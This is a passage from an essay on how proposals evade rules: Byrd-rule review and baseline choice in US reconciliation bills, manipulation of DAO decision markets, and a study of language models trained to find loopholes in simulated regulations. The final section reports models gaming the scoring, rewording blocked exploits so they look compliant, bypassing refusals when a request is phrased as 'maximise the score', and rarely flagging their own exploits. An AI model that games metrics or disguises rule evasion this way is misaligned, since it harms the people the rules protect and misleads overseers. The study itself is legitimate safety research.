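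Suppose a tax cut costs $100 billion a year, and the budget resolution allows $800 billion over ten years. A permanent version exceeds the limit because it costs $1 trillion over those ten years, and it fails the fifth test because it keeps costing money afterwards. A version that expires after eight years costs $800 billion and then nothing. If Congress renews it, as everyone expects, it costs $1 trillion over the first ten years and $2 trillion over the first twenty. CBO can't count the renewal because it has to score the bill as written.

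Republicans relied on expiry dates, or sunset clauses, in three large tax cuts:

- **2001:** The whole law expired at the end of 2010, nine months before the budget period did. It abolished the federal estate tax for people who died in 2010 and brought the tax back in full for 2011. Nobody raised an objection under the Byrd rule.
- **2003:** Several tax cuts for families expired after 2004, and lower rates on dividends and capital gains expired after 2008. These dates fell well inside the budget period, so their main use was to keep the cost to the $350 billion that a few hesitant Republican senators would accept.
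- **2017:** Most cuts for individuals expired after 2025, while the cut in the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% was permanent. A slower inflation adjustment to tax brackets, also permanent, helped to pay for the corporate cut after the budget period ended.

People who expected Congress to renew the tax cuts were mostly right. In 2010 Congress extended the 2001 and 2003 cuts for two years, and at the start of 2013 it made most of them permanent. It made most of the 2017 cuts permanent in 2025. But the expiry dates had some effect because they forced another vote, which Democrats used in 2013 to let tax rates rise for people with the highest incomes.

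The House version of the 2025 bill contained new expiry dates. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Estimates $3 Trillion of Debt from House-Passed OBBBA* estimated that the bill would add nearly $3 trillion to the debt by 2034, including interest, as written, and roughly $5 trillion if Congress made its temporary parts permanent.

### The Byrd bath

Most disputes over the rule end before the bill reaches the Senate floor. In a review that senators call the "Byrd bath", staff from both parties argue over individual provisions before the parliamentarian, who advises which would need 60 votes. Sponsors usually drop or rewrite those provisions.

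If a provision breaks the Byrd rule, any senator can raise a point of order, or formal objection, against it. The presiding officer decides, normally on the parliamentarian's advice. If the objection succeeds, the provision comes out, nobody may offer it again as an amendment, and the rest of the bill goes ahead. The sponsor can save the provision only by persuading 60 senators to waive the rule.

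The rule does constrain majorities. By September 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service, senators had raised 83 points of order under it, and 73 had succeeded at least in part. Senators had also voted on 69 motions to waive the rule and rejected 60, including 23 that at least 51 senators supported. These figures exclude provisions that sponsors withdrew on advice or never wrote.

The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advised against dozens of provisions in the 2025 bill. Republicans gave up on several important ones, which would have:

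- made it harder to challenge the federal government's actions in court, as Roll Call's *Injunction, immigration provisions caught in Byrd rule review* (2025) describes;
- charged new federal employees more for their pensions unless they gave up civil service protections, and let the executive branch abolish agencies without congressional oversight, according to The Hill;
- repealed federal rules on vehicle emissions, as E&E News' *Parliamentarian rules against IRA, permitting provisions in megabill* reports;
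- made parents obtain a certificate before claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers, one of the items in the Senate Budget Committee's *More Provisions Violate Byrd Rule* (2025), a list published by the committee's Democrats.

They rewrote others, including these:

| Provision that failed the review | Version that became law |
| --- | --- |
| Remove gun silencers from a law that requires registration and a $200 tax | Cut the tax to zero but keep registration |
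| Exempt a few religious colleges from a tax on endowment income | Exempt every college with fewer than 3,000 paying students |
| Reduce the maximum funding of the federal consumer finance regulator to zero | Reduce it by almost half |
| Limit the taxes on health providers that states use to fund Medicaid, starting in 2027 | Similar limits, starting in 2028 |

Some of these changes suggest that the rule worked, since halving a regulator's funding is a budget decision, whereas eliminating it is close to abolishing the regulator. The college exemption looks more like a nearest unblocked strategy. Democrats had objected that the first version favoured Hillsdale College, a conservative Christian college in Michigan, and Hillsdale is small enough to benefit from the second version too.

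The silencer provision may still end the registration requirement, as the first version would have. Gun groups sued as soon as the bill became law, arguing that Congress had based registration on its power to tax and that a tax of zero can't support it. Several states had made a similar argument against the 2010 health law. In 2017 Republicans cut that law's penalty for not having health insurance to zero but kept the legal duty to have it, which they doubted they could repeal through reconciliation. The states then sued to have the duty declared unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court dismissed their case in 2021 because they lacked standing.

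Legislators can also rewrite a regulation as a spending measure. The House bill would have stopped states from enforcing their laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. Senators changed the ban into a condition of receiving federal broadband money, and the parliamentarian allowed it. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision because members disliked the policy.

### Two scores for one law

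By 2025 the 2017 tax cuts for individuals were about to expire, and Republicans wanted to make them permanent. CBO's usual baseline follows current law, under which these taxes would go up in 2026. Measured against that baseline, the extension would cost more than the $1.5 trillion that the budget resolution allowed the Finance Committee and would add to deficits after 2034, so the bill would fail the second and fifth tests.

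Republicans instead used a "current policy" baseline, which assumed that the tax cuts would continue anyway, so extending them appeared to cost nothing. The budget resolution had authorised Lindsey Graham, the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, to adjust the baseline this way. The adjustment covered 26 provisions of the 2017 law (Congressional Budget Office, 2025).

CBO published estimates on both baselines. The House Budget Committee Democrats' *CBO Confirms the Republicans' Big Ugly Law Explodes the Deficit* (2025) gives the final figures for the change in deficits from 2025 to 2034:

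| | Current law | Current policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finance Committee's part | +$3,568 billion | −$194 billion |
| Whole law | +$3,383 billion | −$380 billion |

The two totals for the whole law differ by about $3.76 trillion, although people pay the same taxes under both. The choice of baseline also changed the result of the fifth test. In the Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), a letter about a late draft, its director wrote that the Finance Committee's part would add to deficits after 2034 under the usual baseline but not under Graham's.

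Suppose Congress renews the $100-billion-a-year tax cut from the earlier example for ten years when it expires. Under a current-law baseline, the official scores are $800 billion for the first eight years and $1 trillion for the renewal, which together equal the $1.8 trillion the government loses. If the renewal is instead scored against current policy, its score is zero, and the two scores total only $800 billion. A current-policy baseline would still count the whole cost if CBO also treated the original tax cut as lasting. Switching baselines leaves out $1 trillion because the cut is treated as temporary in the first bill and permanent in the second.

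The 2025 law combined expiring tax cuts with a current-policy score. Its new deductions for tips and overtime expire after 2028 and were scored as temporary, while the baseline included the 2017 tax cuts as if they would have continued.

### The vote on the baseline

On 29 June the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, raised the first objection, a point of order against his own party's text under the fifth test. The Washington Examiner's *Senate spars over Trump agenda budget tactic as Democrats cry 'hypocrisy'* (2025) explains that he wanted to establish Graham's power to set the baseline. The presiding officer rejected the objection, as Thune had hoped. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, appealed, and the next day the Senate upheld the ruling by 53 votes to 47. Thune then did the same with the second test, and the Senate again voted 53 to 47.

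A vote gave Republicans a stronger precedent than a ruling would have, because the most authoritative precedents are those set by the Senate itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Points of Order, Rulings, and Appeals in the Senate*. Democrats would also have needed 60 votes to overturn either ruling, so a threshold that usually helps senators who object to a provision protected the majority.

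The presiding officer's reasons appear in the Congressional Record (2025), the official account of the debates. Section 312 of the Budget Act makes the Budget Committee's estimates decisive, so the presiding officer would not find a violation unless the committee, through its chairman, asserted one. The chairman, Graham, had also sponsored the text under challenge, so in effect he decided whether his own proposal broke the rule.

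Republicans argued that they were following the rules. Both chambers had passed the resolution that gave Graham his authority, and he said the parliamentarian had told Republicans that he could set the baseline. He cited changes that earlier chairmen of the committee had made for a farm bill in 2008 and for Head Start, a preschool programme, in 2022. Thune added that President Barack Obama's officials had used a current-policy baseline when Congress extended earlier tax cuts. Republicans also thought it misleading to call an extension a tax cut when people would keep paying the same rates.

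Democrats replied that nobody had ever used such a baseline in reconciliation. Jeff Merkley, the committee's senior Democrat, said the Head Start change had never appeared in a reconciliation bill and that the official estimate of the Obama-era extension had used current law. He pointed out that CBO's usual estimate was more than twice the $1.5 trillion limit. Two days before Thune's first objection, the committee's Democrats had said the parliamentarian had not resolved the question. Her office doesn't discuss its advice with the press, so the two parties' accounts are hard to reconcile.

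Republicans had the better case on the wording. Section 312 refers to the committee's estimates, and the Congressional Research Service had described the committee's role the same way three years earlier. Republicans also had a reasonable complaint about the usual baseline, which assumes that large spending programmes such as food aid continue after their legal authority expires but does not assume the same for most tax cuts.

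They had a much weaker case on the purpose of the fifth test, which is to stop a simple majority from adding to deficits indefinitely. The law makes a very expensive set of tax cuts permanent, and it passed the Senate when the vice-president broke a 50–50 tie. Using the new baseline was closer to tampering with the measurement than to writing an evasive proposal, because it changed the score without changing the policy.

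### Immigration money and a ballroom

Republicans used reconciliation again in June 2026, to give immigration agencies nearly $70 billion. MacDonough advised that $1 billion for Secret Service work connected with a new White House ballroom would break the Byrd rule. *Senate Republicans drop Trump ballroom funding from immigration bill* (Ferris, 2026) reports that Republicans formally removed the money on 3 June. The next day, Merkley's amendment about the ballroom faced a budget objection. The Senate Democrats' *Wrap Up for Thursday, June 4, 2026* (2026) records 53 votes for a waiver and 46 against, so the amendment failed despite majority support.

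President Donald Trump demanded that Thune fire MacDonough. Roll Call's *Partisan blame game falls on the Senate parliamentarian … again* (2026) reports that Thune defended her as a fair referee whose advice went against both parties. MacDonough's advice doesn't bind senators, and a majority leader can replace her, as Republicans replaced Robert Dove in 2001 after his advice on that year's budget and tax bills. If a presiding officer ignored her and allowed a forbidden provision, opponents would again need 60 votes to reverse the decision.

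The bill's main provisions raised a different problem by bypassing the annual bills through which Congress normally funds agencies. Those bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which gives the minority a chance to demand conditions. Democrats wanted limits on how immigration officers operate. Republicans avoided negotiating over those limits by funding the agencies through reconciliation until late 2029, according to Talking Points Memo's *Senate GOP's Reconciliation Bill Sets a 'Very Bad Precedent'*. William Hoagland of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a research group, told the outlet that the agencies would also receive the money without the detailed instructions that usually come with it.

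Spending money changes the budget, so the first test doesn't stop this. But Byrd also wanted to protect the Senate's ordinary way of making decisions, and here the majority bypassed it by using a category his rule permits.

The new bill mainly spent new money, so the 2025 baseline was of little use. A third bill, worth $350 billion and mostly for defence, had stalled by November. Santaliz (2026) reports in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* that House Republicans refused to add so much to the debt without spending cuts. Their views on debt held the bill back more than the Byrd rule did.

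### Why the review missed the baseline

The Byrd bath is good at catching single provisions. Opponents have a strong reason to read every line, they can object before anyone votes, and a successful objection removes only the offending text. Even a determined majority dropped money for the president's ballroom and its limits on lawsuits.

But the current-policy baseline wasn't in any line of the bill, so opponents had no provision to strike. The person who had chosen the baseline also had the power to correct it. If section 312 had referred to CBO's usual estimates instead of the committee's, the extension would have failed two tests, and Republicans would have needed either 60 votes or another set of expiry dates.

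Sunset clauses would be less useful for raising the score under futarchy. CBO must assume that a policy will end on its expiry date, but traders bet on what will happen. If they expect a costly policy to continue, they will include the later costs in the price. A court applying a prohibited list might still be fooled. Suppose the list forbids closing a village's school permanently, and a mining company proposes closing a mountain valley's school for nine years. Most families leave within two years. When the nine years are up, the company proposes a renewal, and officials find that keeping the school closed harms nobody, because they measure harm against a baseline in which it is already shut and the children have gone.

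## Proposals in token organisations governed by decision markets

Decision markets already govern some online organisations called decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members have argued over proposals that broke no rule. Members of a DAO own tokens. Software on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions, holds the organisation's money and carries out approved decisions. In most DAOs members vote much as shareholders do, as Weiss (2026) explains in *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*. A few large holders often have most of the power, according to *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026).

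A smaller group uses futarchy, with the price of a token as the metric. *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, research by the crypto investment firm Galaxy, counted 22 DAOs in October 2026 whose decision markets govern $50.5 million in total. The best known is MetaDAO, which also helps new projects sell tokens and then runs decision markets for them.

### How a proposal passes

Neodyme's *Security Peer Review* (2024), an audit of MetaDAO's software, describes how the organisation's decision markets work. Each proposal opens a pass market and a fail market. A trader who deposits one META, MetaDAO's token, receives a pass token and a fail token. Dollars split the same way, and people trade pass tokens only for pass dollars. After a few days the software compares the average prices in the two markets. If the pass price is higher by a set margin, the software carries out the proposal,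 pass tokens turn back into META, and fail tokens become worthless. Otherwise, fail tokens turn back into META and pass tokens become worthless.

In an example from Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana*, the margin is 3%. If the fail price averages $6.00, the pass price must average at least $6.18 for the proposal to pass. As in Hanson's original design, trades in the pass market count only if the proposal passes.

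### A rejected sale and a liquidation

In October 2025 MetaDAO's traders considered selling $6 million of new META to two venture capital firms at $4.0795 a token, at least 30% below the market price. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reports that the sale would have diluted existing holders by 7–8%. The proposal failed after about $878,800 of trading.

The discount gave traders a good reason to reject the proposal. Suppose 20 million tokens existed, worth $6 each, and the firms bought 1.47 million new ones for $6 million. MetaDAO would then be worth $126 million, or about $5.87 a token. The investment would have to add another $2.8 million in value to bring the price back to $6.

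The rejected proposal was a milder version of Hanson's $1-for-60% deal, but issuing cheap tokens lowers the price of each one, so using token price as the metric protected the holders here. META rose more than 16% as the vote ended, partly because of the rejection and partly because of a popular token sale on MetaDAO's platform.

A token's price gives much less protection to people who own no tokens. Ranger Finance, a trading platform, raised $8 million in a token sale through MetaDAO in January 2026. On 3 March, some holders, who accused its team of overstating revenue before the sale, proposed taking back the remaining money. SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Liquidation Divides Opinions on Futarchic Markets* reports that the proposal passed after three days of trading and that $5.04 million was withdrawn for redistribution to holders.

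Ranger later closed, and its co-founder Barrett Williams said that employees and suppliers would not be paid in full. SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Winds Down After Delayed Funding, Treasury Liquidation & Drift Exploit* reports that he partly blames the liquidation, along with delayed funding and an attack on another trading platform. The holders may have had good reason to withdraw their money, but the market reflected unpaid wages only to the extent that traders expected them to affect the token's price.

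### The ZKFG buyout

Another dispute in 2026 concerned harm to the token holders themselves. A project had raised $969,000 through MetaDAO to build a privacy tool, and its investors held a token called ZKFG. The team then built Zinc instead, a very profitable game with its own token. Live Bitcoin News' *ZKFG Buyout Battle Escalates as Zinc Moves to Block New MetaDAO Proposal* (2026) reports that no formal legal document covered the change.

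In June, holders of about 65% of the circulating ZKFG tokens and Zinc's founder proposed buying out everyone else at $0.15 a token. According to Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's Futarchy Just Executed Its First Onchain Take-Private as ZKFG-008 Passes* (2026), the proposal passed after $647,450 of trading, with the pass market closing at $0.1614 and the fail market at $0.1545.

One holder, Malisha Stanojevic, argued that ZKFG would be worth at least $2.15 if Zinc paid the ZKFG treasury its proper share of revenue. SolanaFloor's *New $ZINC Proposal Promises Buyout and Airdrop to Early Supporters* also reports the reply that he was upset about a trade going wrong.

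The revenue figures lend some support to his complaint. Zinc planned to set aside 1% of its revenue for the ZKFG treasury, and Solana Compass' *ZINC Blocks MetaDAO Buyout Proposal as Governance Dispute Heads to Private Talks* put that revenue at $57.8 million a year. The treasury would therefore receive $578,000 a year, or about 10 cents for each of the roughly 5.8 million tokens outside it. Fifteen cents looks cheap for that, unless traders expected the game's popularity to fade or the payments to stop.

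The decision market couldn't settle the argument because it compared the buyout with what traders expected if the proposal failed, not with what Zinc owed the holders. If traders expected Zinc to withhold the money, the fail price would be low and $0.15 would look generous. By contrast, shareholders in many American buyouts can ask a court to determine a fair price.

The pass price was also higher than the $0.15 on offer. Some buyers may have expected the deal to collapse or improve, since ZKFG was trading at about $0.156 elsewhere. People who want a proposal to pass can also have a reason to overpay.

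### Buying approval

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on the research forum ethresear.ch, explains when overpaying makes sense. Suppose a consultant asks a DAO for $1 million for work it doesn't need. The token trades at $1.00 in the fail market, and sceptics think it would be worth $0.98 after the payment. The DAO requires a 2% margin, so the consultant has to keep the pass price at $1.02 by buying every pass token people offer at that price. Each one costs $0.04 too much. If people sell q tokens, the consultant's profit is

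$1,000,000 − $0.04q,

which is positive until q reaches 25 million. If they sell 10 million, the purchases lose $400,000 and the consultant still makes $600,000. If the proposal fails, the consultant gets the purchase money back and loses only the cost of submitting the proposal.

If the fall to $0.98 reflects only the lost $1 million, the DAO has 50 million tokens, and opponents would have to sell half of them to remove the consultant's profit. A 10% margin would help, because the consultant would then overpay by $0.12 a token and opponents would need to sell only 8.3 million. But useful proposals would also have to raise the price by 10%.

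A holder who sells a token gives it up if the proposal passes, so some holders may not sell even for four cents more than the token is worth. Suppose a holder thinks the token is really worth $1.20, and would be worth $1.18 after the payment. Selling at $1.02 would be a bad deal, so the holder does nothing despite opposing the proposal. Short selling also lets people who own no tokens bet against the proposal, but they could lose heavily if the consultant knows something they don't.

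The consultant's proposal isn't evasive in the full sense, because it lowers the token's real value and passes only because the price is wrong.

### Threatening the organisation

A threat can get a bad proposal approved even when the prices are right. In another of the post's examples, a liquidity provider (a firm that makes a token easier to buy and sell) asks a DAO to renew its grant for $500,000. The service is worth only $100,000. Traders think the token would be worth $0.99 with the grant and $1.00 without it, so the proposal should fail.

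The firm then threatens to withdraw its liquidity and support if it doesn't get the grant. Traders believe it, and the fail price drops to $0.965. With a 2% margin, the pass price now has to reach only

$0.965 × 1.02 = $0.9843,

and $0.99 is enough. The firm collects $400,000 more than its service is worth without buying a single token, and it never has to carry out the threat.

The DAO might do better if everyone knew it never gave in to threats, because firms would then have less reason to make them. But the DAO can't commit to that policy under futarchy, which compares only the results of passing or rejecting the current proposal.

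Such threats require the power to do harm and little concern for reputation. New proposers often lack the power, and established ones usually want future business. The post nevertheless argues that the danger is greater in crypto than in ordinary business, because people can act under pseudonyms or from countries where a DAO would struggle to sue them.

### Why written conditions are not enough

A DAO could require proposers to sign contracts, but a proposer can take the money and skip the work without breaking one. In the post's example, a proposer asks for $300,000 to arrange a partnership that costs $180,000 to deliver, under terms that leave delivery to the proposer's discretion. Suppose the proposer must pay $0.03 more for each pass token than it would be worth without the work. If people sell 4 million tokens, buying approval costs $120,000, which is less than delivering the partnership,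 so the proposer buys approval and skips the work. If they sell 10 million, it would cost $300,000, so the proposer does the work instead, which makes the tokens worth their price.

Even if the DAO banned discretionary terms, the consultant might still deliver every unnecessary report on time, and the liquidity provider might be free to leave once its old grant ends.

Some prohibitions work well as software. Neodyme found a flaw that let one proposal determine the result of another, and MetaDAO fixed it by giving each proposal separate authority over its own markets. Checking whether a DAO needs a consultant is hard to automate, unlike checking which account controls a market.

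### What reviewers would have to judge

The post therefore recommends that trusted reviewers reject some proposals before trading starts and penalise abusive ones. It relies mainly on short selling to deal with the consultant's payment, but the other cases need someone to judge the terms.

Reviewers would have to decide, for example, which missing details matter. Suppose a proposer wants $750,000 for a deal with unnamed trading firms. A sceptic thinks there is a 60% chance that the deal is bad, in which case betting against it would earn $26,000, and a 40% chance that it is good, in which case the bet would lose $60,000. The expected loss is $8,400, so the sceptic does not bet, despite thinking the deal is probably bad. But honest proposers may also keep details secret, to buy tokens cheaply before revealing good news.

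It may be even harder to tell a threat from a warning. A liquidity provider that says it can't afford to stay without a grant may be telling the truth, and traders need that information.

The post concedes that this power is dangerous, because reviewers could let their own harmful proposals through and block other people's attempts to counter them. Review removes some of the market's weaknesses but requires trust in a central group. Even so, the author knows of no other defence that covers all the attacks.

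MetaDAO already has a limited form of gatekeeper. According to its *Token Transparency Filing*, a group of keyholders can remove or cancel proposals that can't otherwise be carried out. Three must agree, out of five or six (the filing gives both numbers). The company that directs the group receives up to $240,000 a month from MetaDAO under a budget that traders approved, so it has a stake in some of the proposals it could cancel. MetaDAO plans to give up these powers eventually.

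Even a narrow power to invalidate proposals can be contentious. An earlier version of the ZKFG buyout passed, but MetaDAO's team declared it invalid because it had no escrow account for the buyers' money, its terms on intellectual property were unclear, and some of its software instructions didn't work. Live Bitcoin News reports a commentator's complaint that the team invalidated the proposal after requesting and receiving a deposit. A reviewer could use a checklist to find a missing escrow account or a faulty instruction, but would have needed much more discretion to decide whether $0.15 was a fair price.

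### Would holders mark the token down further?

A commenter on the post thought the problem was more theoretical than practical. If a DAO lets someone take 2% of its value, the commenter argued, holders will expect others to try, so the pass price should fall by much more than 2%. The commenter compared the DAO to a country that pays a little tribute and so loses the obvious limit of paying nothing. When someone asked Kleros, another crypto organisation, for an unadvertised job at above-market pay, the commenter thought the direct cost might be 1–2% but would have valued the token 5–10% lower.

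With a 7% reduction, the consultant would overpay by $0.09 a token, and with 10 million sold the profit would fall from $600,000 to $100,000. The liquidity provider's grant would fail, because $0.93 is below the required $0.9843.

The author answered that a DAO that approves one bad payment still applies the same test to the next, so it can still reject that one. The author added that if proposals are cheap to submit, people will already be trying anything that might work, and that a successful attack may alert defenders as well as other attackers.

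The commenter replied that approval would also reveal that the DAO was easy to exploit, which would lower the pass price even if approval caused no further harm. The author agreed that this could help, but pointed out that it works only because the price reflects what a decision reveals as well as what it causes, which other proposers can exploit. For example, they could ask for money just before news that might make a poor project look worthwhile.

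The markdown also doesn't make every holder sell. Someone who values the token at $1.20 would still value it at about $1.12 after a 7% reduction, and would refuse to sell at $1.02. The reply is stronger against threats, as the author accepts, but a large enough threat still works. If a threat pushed the fail price down to $0.90, the grant would need a pass price of only $0.918, so it would pass at $0.93.

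The discounted META sale gives the commenter some support, since traders rejected a deal that would have cost holders a few per cent. But it is a weak test of the consultant's strategy, because there is no sign that anyone spent heavily to keep the deal's pass price up.

### From a token to a national metric

Threats would carry over to a national metric quite easily. Suppose a mining company demands a subsidy that would lower the welfare score from 0.600 to 0.595, and threatens to close its mines if it doesn't get one. If traders believe that closing the mines would reduce the score to 0.580, they will expect the score to be 0.015 higher with the subsidy than without it, which is more than the 0.01 needed for approval. A government has more ways to respond than a DAO, and a company with mines can't easily disappear. But the company may be free to close them, and officials might struggle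 to prove that it did so as punishment.

Buying approval would work somewhat differently with contracts on national welfare. Someone can sell one without giving up a share in the country, so opponents would be less reluctant to sell. But approval is cheap to defend when a policy changes the score only slightly. Suppose a policy worth $10 million to a company would lower the score from 0.600 to 0.595. The company would have to hold the pass price at $0.61, overpaying by 1.5 cents a contract, so opponents would need to sell it about 667 million contracts to wipe out its profit. It would need $407 million to buy that many. Both sides might then have to wait years for officials to measure welfare, which could discourage opponents who have nothing else at stake.

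The commenter's reply would not protect interests that the metric leaves out. If traders expected one village closure to lead to ten more, and each raised the welfare score, they would mark the proposal up. Galaxy's *Prediction Markets' Next Frontier* acknowledges that decision markets are less suitable for goals that a token price can't capture. *Futarchy in decentralized science* (2025) examines markets tied to indicators that members choose democratically. These indicators could cover more of those goals, but would still miss any that the members left out.

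National reviewers would have a harder job than a DAO's reviewers, who can concentrate on whether a proposal cheats the token's holders. Those holders can usually sell if they dislike a decision. In the mountain valley, reviewers would also have to consider residents who own no contracts and can't escape a policy's effects by selling.

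## Language models searching for loopholes in simulated regulations

People did most of the searching in the cases so far, but language models can now do some of it. The most direct evidence comes from *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, which trained models to score well under simulated regulations without ever telling them to look for loopholes. The models still found many of the loopholes that real regulators had eventually closed.

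### The 72 environments

Each environment in the study is a simulated setting with written rules and a way to earn points. There are three kinds:

- **Historical (32):** The researchers took real regulations and removed the later amendments that had closed known loopholes. The subjects include insider trading, bankruptcy, drug patents and airline tickets.
- **Synthetic (20):** A language model invented institutions with planted loopholes, and people checked them. The researchers' template was a school system that could raise its graduation rate by persuading weak students to leave.
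- **Fictional (20):** The model moved each synthetic environment to an invented world, such as a magical academy, and kept the same rules and numbers.

The researchers used the removed amendments as an answer key. They counted an amendment as matched if a model's plan exploited the gap that the amendment had closed.

In the airline environment, a traveller earns one point for each dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. This score measures a private gain, unlike the official metric in futarchy, but the search for loopholes works in much the same way.

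### How the model learned

The model received the regulation, the scoring system and the current prohibitions, but not the answer key, the list of actions the simulator recognised, or the rules for working out their consequences. In each round it wrote six plans in ordinary prose. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, identified the actions in each plan, applied fixed rules to estimate the results, and added up the points.

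The first model then received a reward for each plan, which was zero if the plan broke a prohibition. A permitted plan got 0.5, or 1 if it beat the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the permitted plans in that round.

Suppose the best score so far is 100. Two of the six plans break a prohibition, and the other four score 40, 80, 120 and 150. If the ranking bonuses are evenly spaced, the permitted plans receive 0.5, 0.83, 1.67 and 2. The average over all six is 0.83, and training makes plans above that average more likely.

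Gemini also turned each successful exploit into a patch, which was added to the prohibitions for the next round. After ten rounds, the model had written 60 plans. The reward did not depend on whether a plan defeated the purpose of the regulation, and neither does Hanson's basic rule.

### How much it found

The main model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba. The researchers compared the trained model with three search methods that left the model unchanged. One generated 60 plans at once, another generated them in rounds with the growing list of patches, and the third repeatedly combined and altered the best plans.

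| Method | Historical patches matched | Precision on historical set | Synthetic patches matched | Fictional patches matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| 60 plans at once | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Combining and altering plans | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Rounds with patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

Precision is the share of discovered strategies that matched at least one real patch. Training gave the best results on real regulations, but most of the ability was present before training, since writing 60 plans at once without it matched almost 54% of the patches. On the planted loopholes, training gave no clear advantage. The researchers explain that a planted environment has one main weakness, so there is little left to find after a search finds it.

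Four other open models, trained the same way, matched 46% to 52% of the historical patches, so the result isn't specific to one model.

The models may have remembered some of the answers, because the historical loopholes were public long before anyone trained the models. The fictional environments make memory a less likely explanation for the whole result, as does a further test. The researchers trained the model only on the historical environments, then tested it on the synthetic and fictional ones. At its best, it matched over 15 percentage points more of the patches for those environments than a model trained on them directly.

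The matching was also lenient toward broad plans. One airline plan matched nine of the ten amendments. It recommended buying a ticket to a more distant city, getting off at the connection, taking only hand luggage, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts away from such bookings. This advice does combine several loopholes, but the researchers also counted the plan's suggestion to compare fuel surcharges as exploiting a gap in how airlines audit those surcharges, which seems too loose a match.

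### Drug patents in the order of real reforms

The drug-patent environment is based on a 1984 American law that made it easier to sell generic copies of medicines. If the maker of the original drug sues a generic company over a patent, regulators must usually wait up to 30 months before approving the copy. Drug makers found they could get several delays in a row by adding patents.

The first patch in the experiment allowed only one such delay, as Congress had done in 2003. The next patches limited settlements in which a drug maker pays a generic company to stay off the market. The U.S. Supreme Court had ruled in 2013 that such payments could be challenged under competition law. Later patches capped the total protection for reformulated versions of a drug, limited the number of lawsuits for each drug, and restricted "product hopping", in which a company moves patients to a slightly different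 version before generic copies arrive. Bills in Congress would impose some similar limits, but none had become law.

The sequence suggests that a search could have warned legislators about the second problem while they were fixing the first. It doesn't prove that the model could have predicted the reforms, because the training data for both Qwen and Gemini probably included accounts of them, and Gemini wrote the patches. Three groups of reforms would also fall into the right order by chance one time in six. The researchers call the match a tendency, because the search rewarded points whether or not the results followed history.

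### Penalties, refusals and self-criticism

The researchers tried to discourage loopholes by varying the penalties in the scoring system from zero to 20 times the original values. Higher penalties delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many historical patches the model eventually matched.

The likely reason is that the penalties applied to particular bad outcomes, which a good loophole avoids. In the social-media environment, for example, the penalty for a suspended account is 100 points. Raising it to 2,000 doesn't affect a plan that never gets the account suspended.

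Stating a penalty may even weaken a rule. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models buy supplies under an environmental regulation, with certified suppliers costing nearly twice as much as uncertified ones. Naming a penalty could lead models to treat the legal duty as a cost calculation, which favoured breaking the rule, although some models treated the regulation as binding however it was worded. These agents broke a rule outright, so the finding is only indirectly relevant to proposals that evade one.

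Changes to the training process did not help much either. In three of the historical environments, the model normally matched 70% of the patches. The most effective change, which made its plans less varied, reduced this to 57%.

Refusals depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the request. The model often refused when they bluntly told it to hack the system and find a loophole, but it almost never refused when they asked for a plan with a high score, even though the plans exploited similar gaps. A mining company would not need to mention the villagers to get such a plan, because it could simply ask for a policy that raises the welfare score.

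When asked whether its own strategies were exploitative, the model flagged only 37% of the loopholes on average. It flagged more when a strategy had an obvious legal or ethical problem, and fewer when the loophole lay in an ambiguous procedure or in how several institutions interacted. Fidesz's election rules would be hard to catch for the same reason.

### A hundred rounds of patches

The researchers continued the training for 100 rounds in five historical environments:

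| Regulation | Different loopholes found | Round with the best score | Historical patches matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 70% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 70% |
| Federal purchasing | 46 | 50 | 80% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 80% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 | 30% |

New loopholes kept appearing throughout the 100 rounds. Later plans often used the same trick as earlier ones but worded it so that it seemed to comply with the patches. The argument about the nearest unblocked strategy predicts this pattern, which is clearer here than in Eurisko's warships.

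The patches had some effect. In three environments the best score came within the first dozen or so rounds, and later plans usually scored much lower. In the final round, the pass rate for new plans was zero in every environment except airline tickets, where it was 17%. But the score measured only the gain to the person using the loophole, so later plans with low scores could still have harmed other people.

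Better patches might also have worked faster. Many of Gemini's patches blocked whatever had earned the points but left the mechanism behind it in place. In the mountain valley, a patch like this would ban the sale of ore from empty villages but still let the state cut off the villages' water.

### What the simulation leaves out

Nobody carried out these plans, so their consequences are only as realistic as the simulator's rules. The researchers checked one part of the simulator by asking people whether Gemini had reasonably identified the actions in a sample of plans. The answer was yes in 115 of 128 judgements. This shows that Gemini could usually identify a plan's actions, but not that a real airline or court would react as the simulation assumed.

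A language model also decided which plans matched which patches. Two human reviewers agreed with each other on only 83 of 100 examples, so the question was sometimes hard even for people. After a third reviewer settled their differences, the model agreed with the human judgments on 93. In a few cases, the model gave credit to plans that simply obeyed the later law. One removed pre-ticked consent boxes, as the amendment required.

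The trained models were small by current standards. *Can we rely on law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the results as impressive for such a small model and calls it plausible that the cost of finding loopholes will fall rapidly.

The experiments included no independent challenger and no court applying a general anti-avoidance rule. They also did not test formal checks of the rules, review by human experts, or monitoring after a plan takes effect. The results are therefore good evidence that adding specific prohibitions is a weak defence when used alone, but not evidence of how well legal institutions would cope.

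Futarchy would also make trial and error more expensive. At Hanson's original fee of $100,000 a proposal, submitting all 60 plans would cost $6 million. A proposer would first have to test them in a simulation that predicts how traders would price each one.

### Asking models for tax strategies

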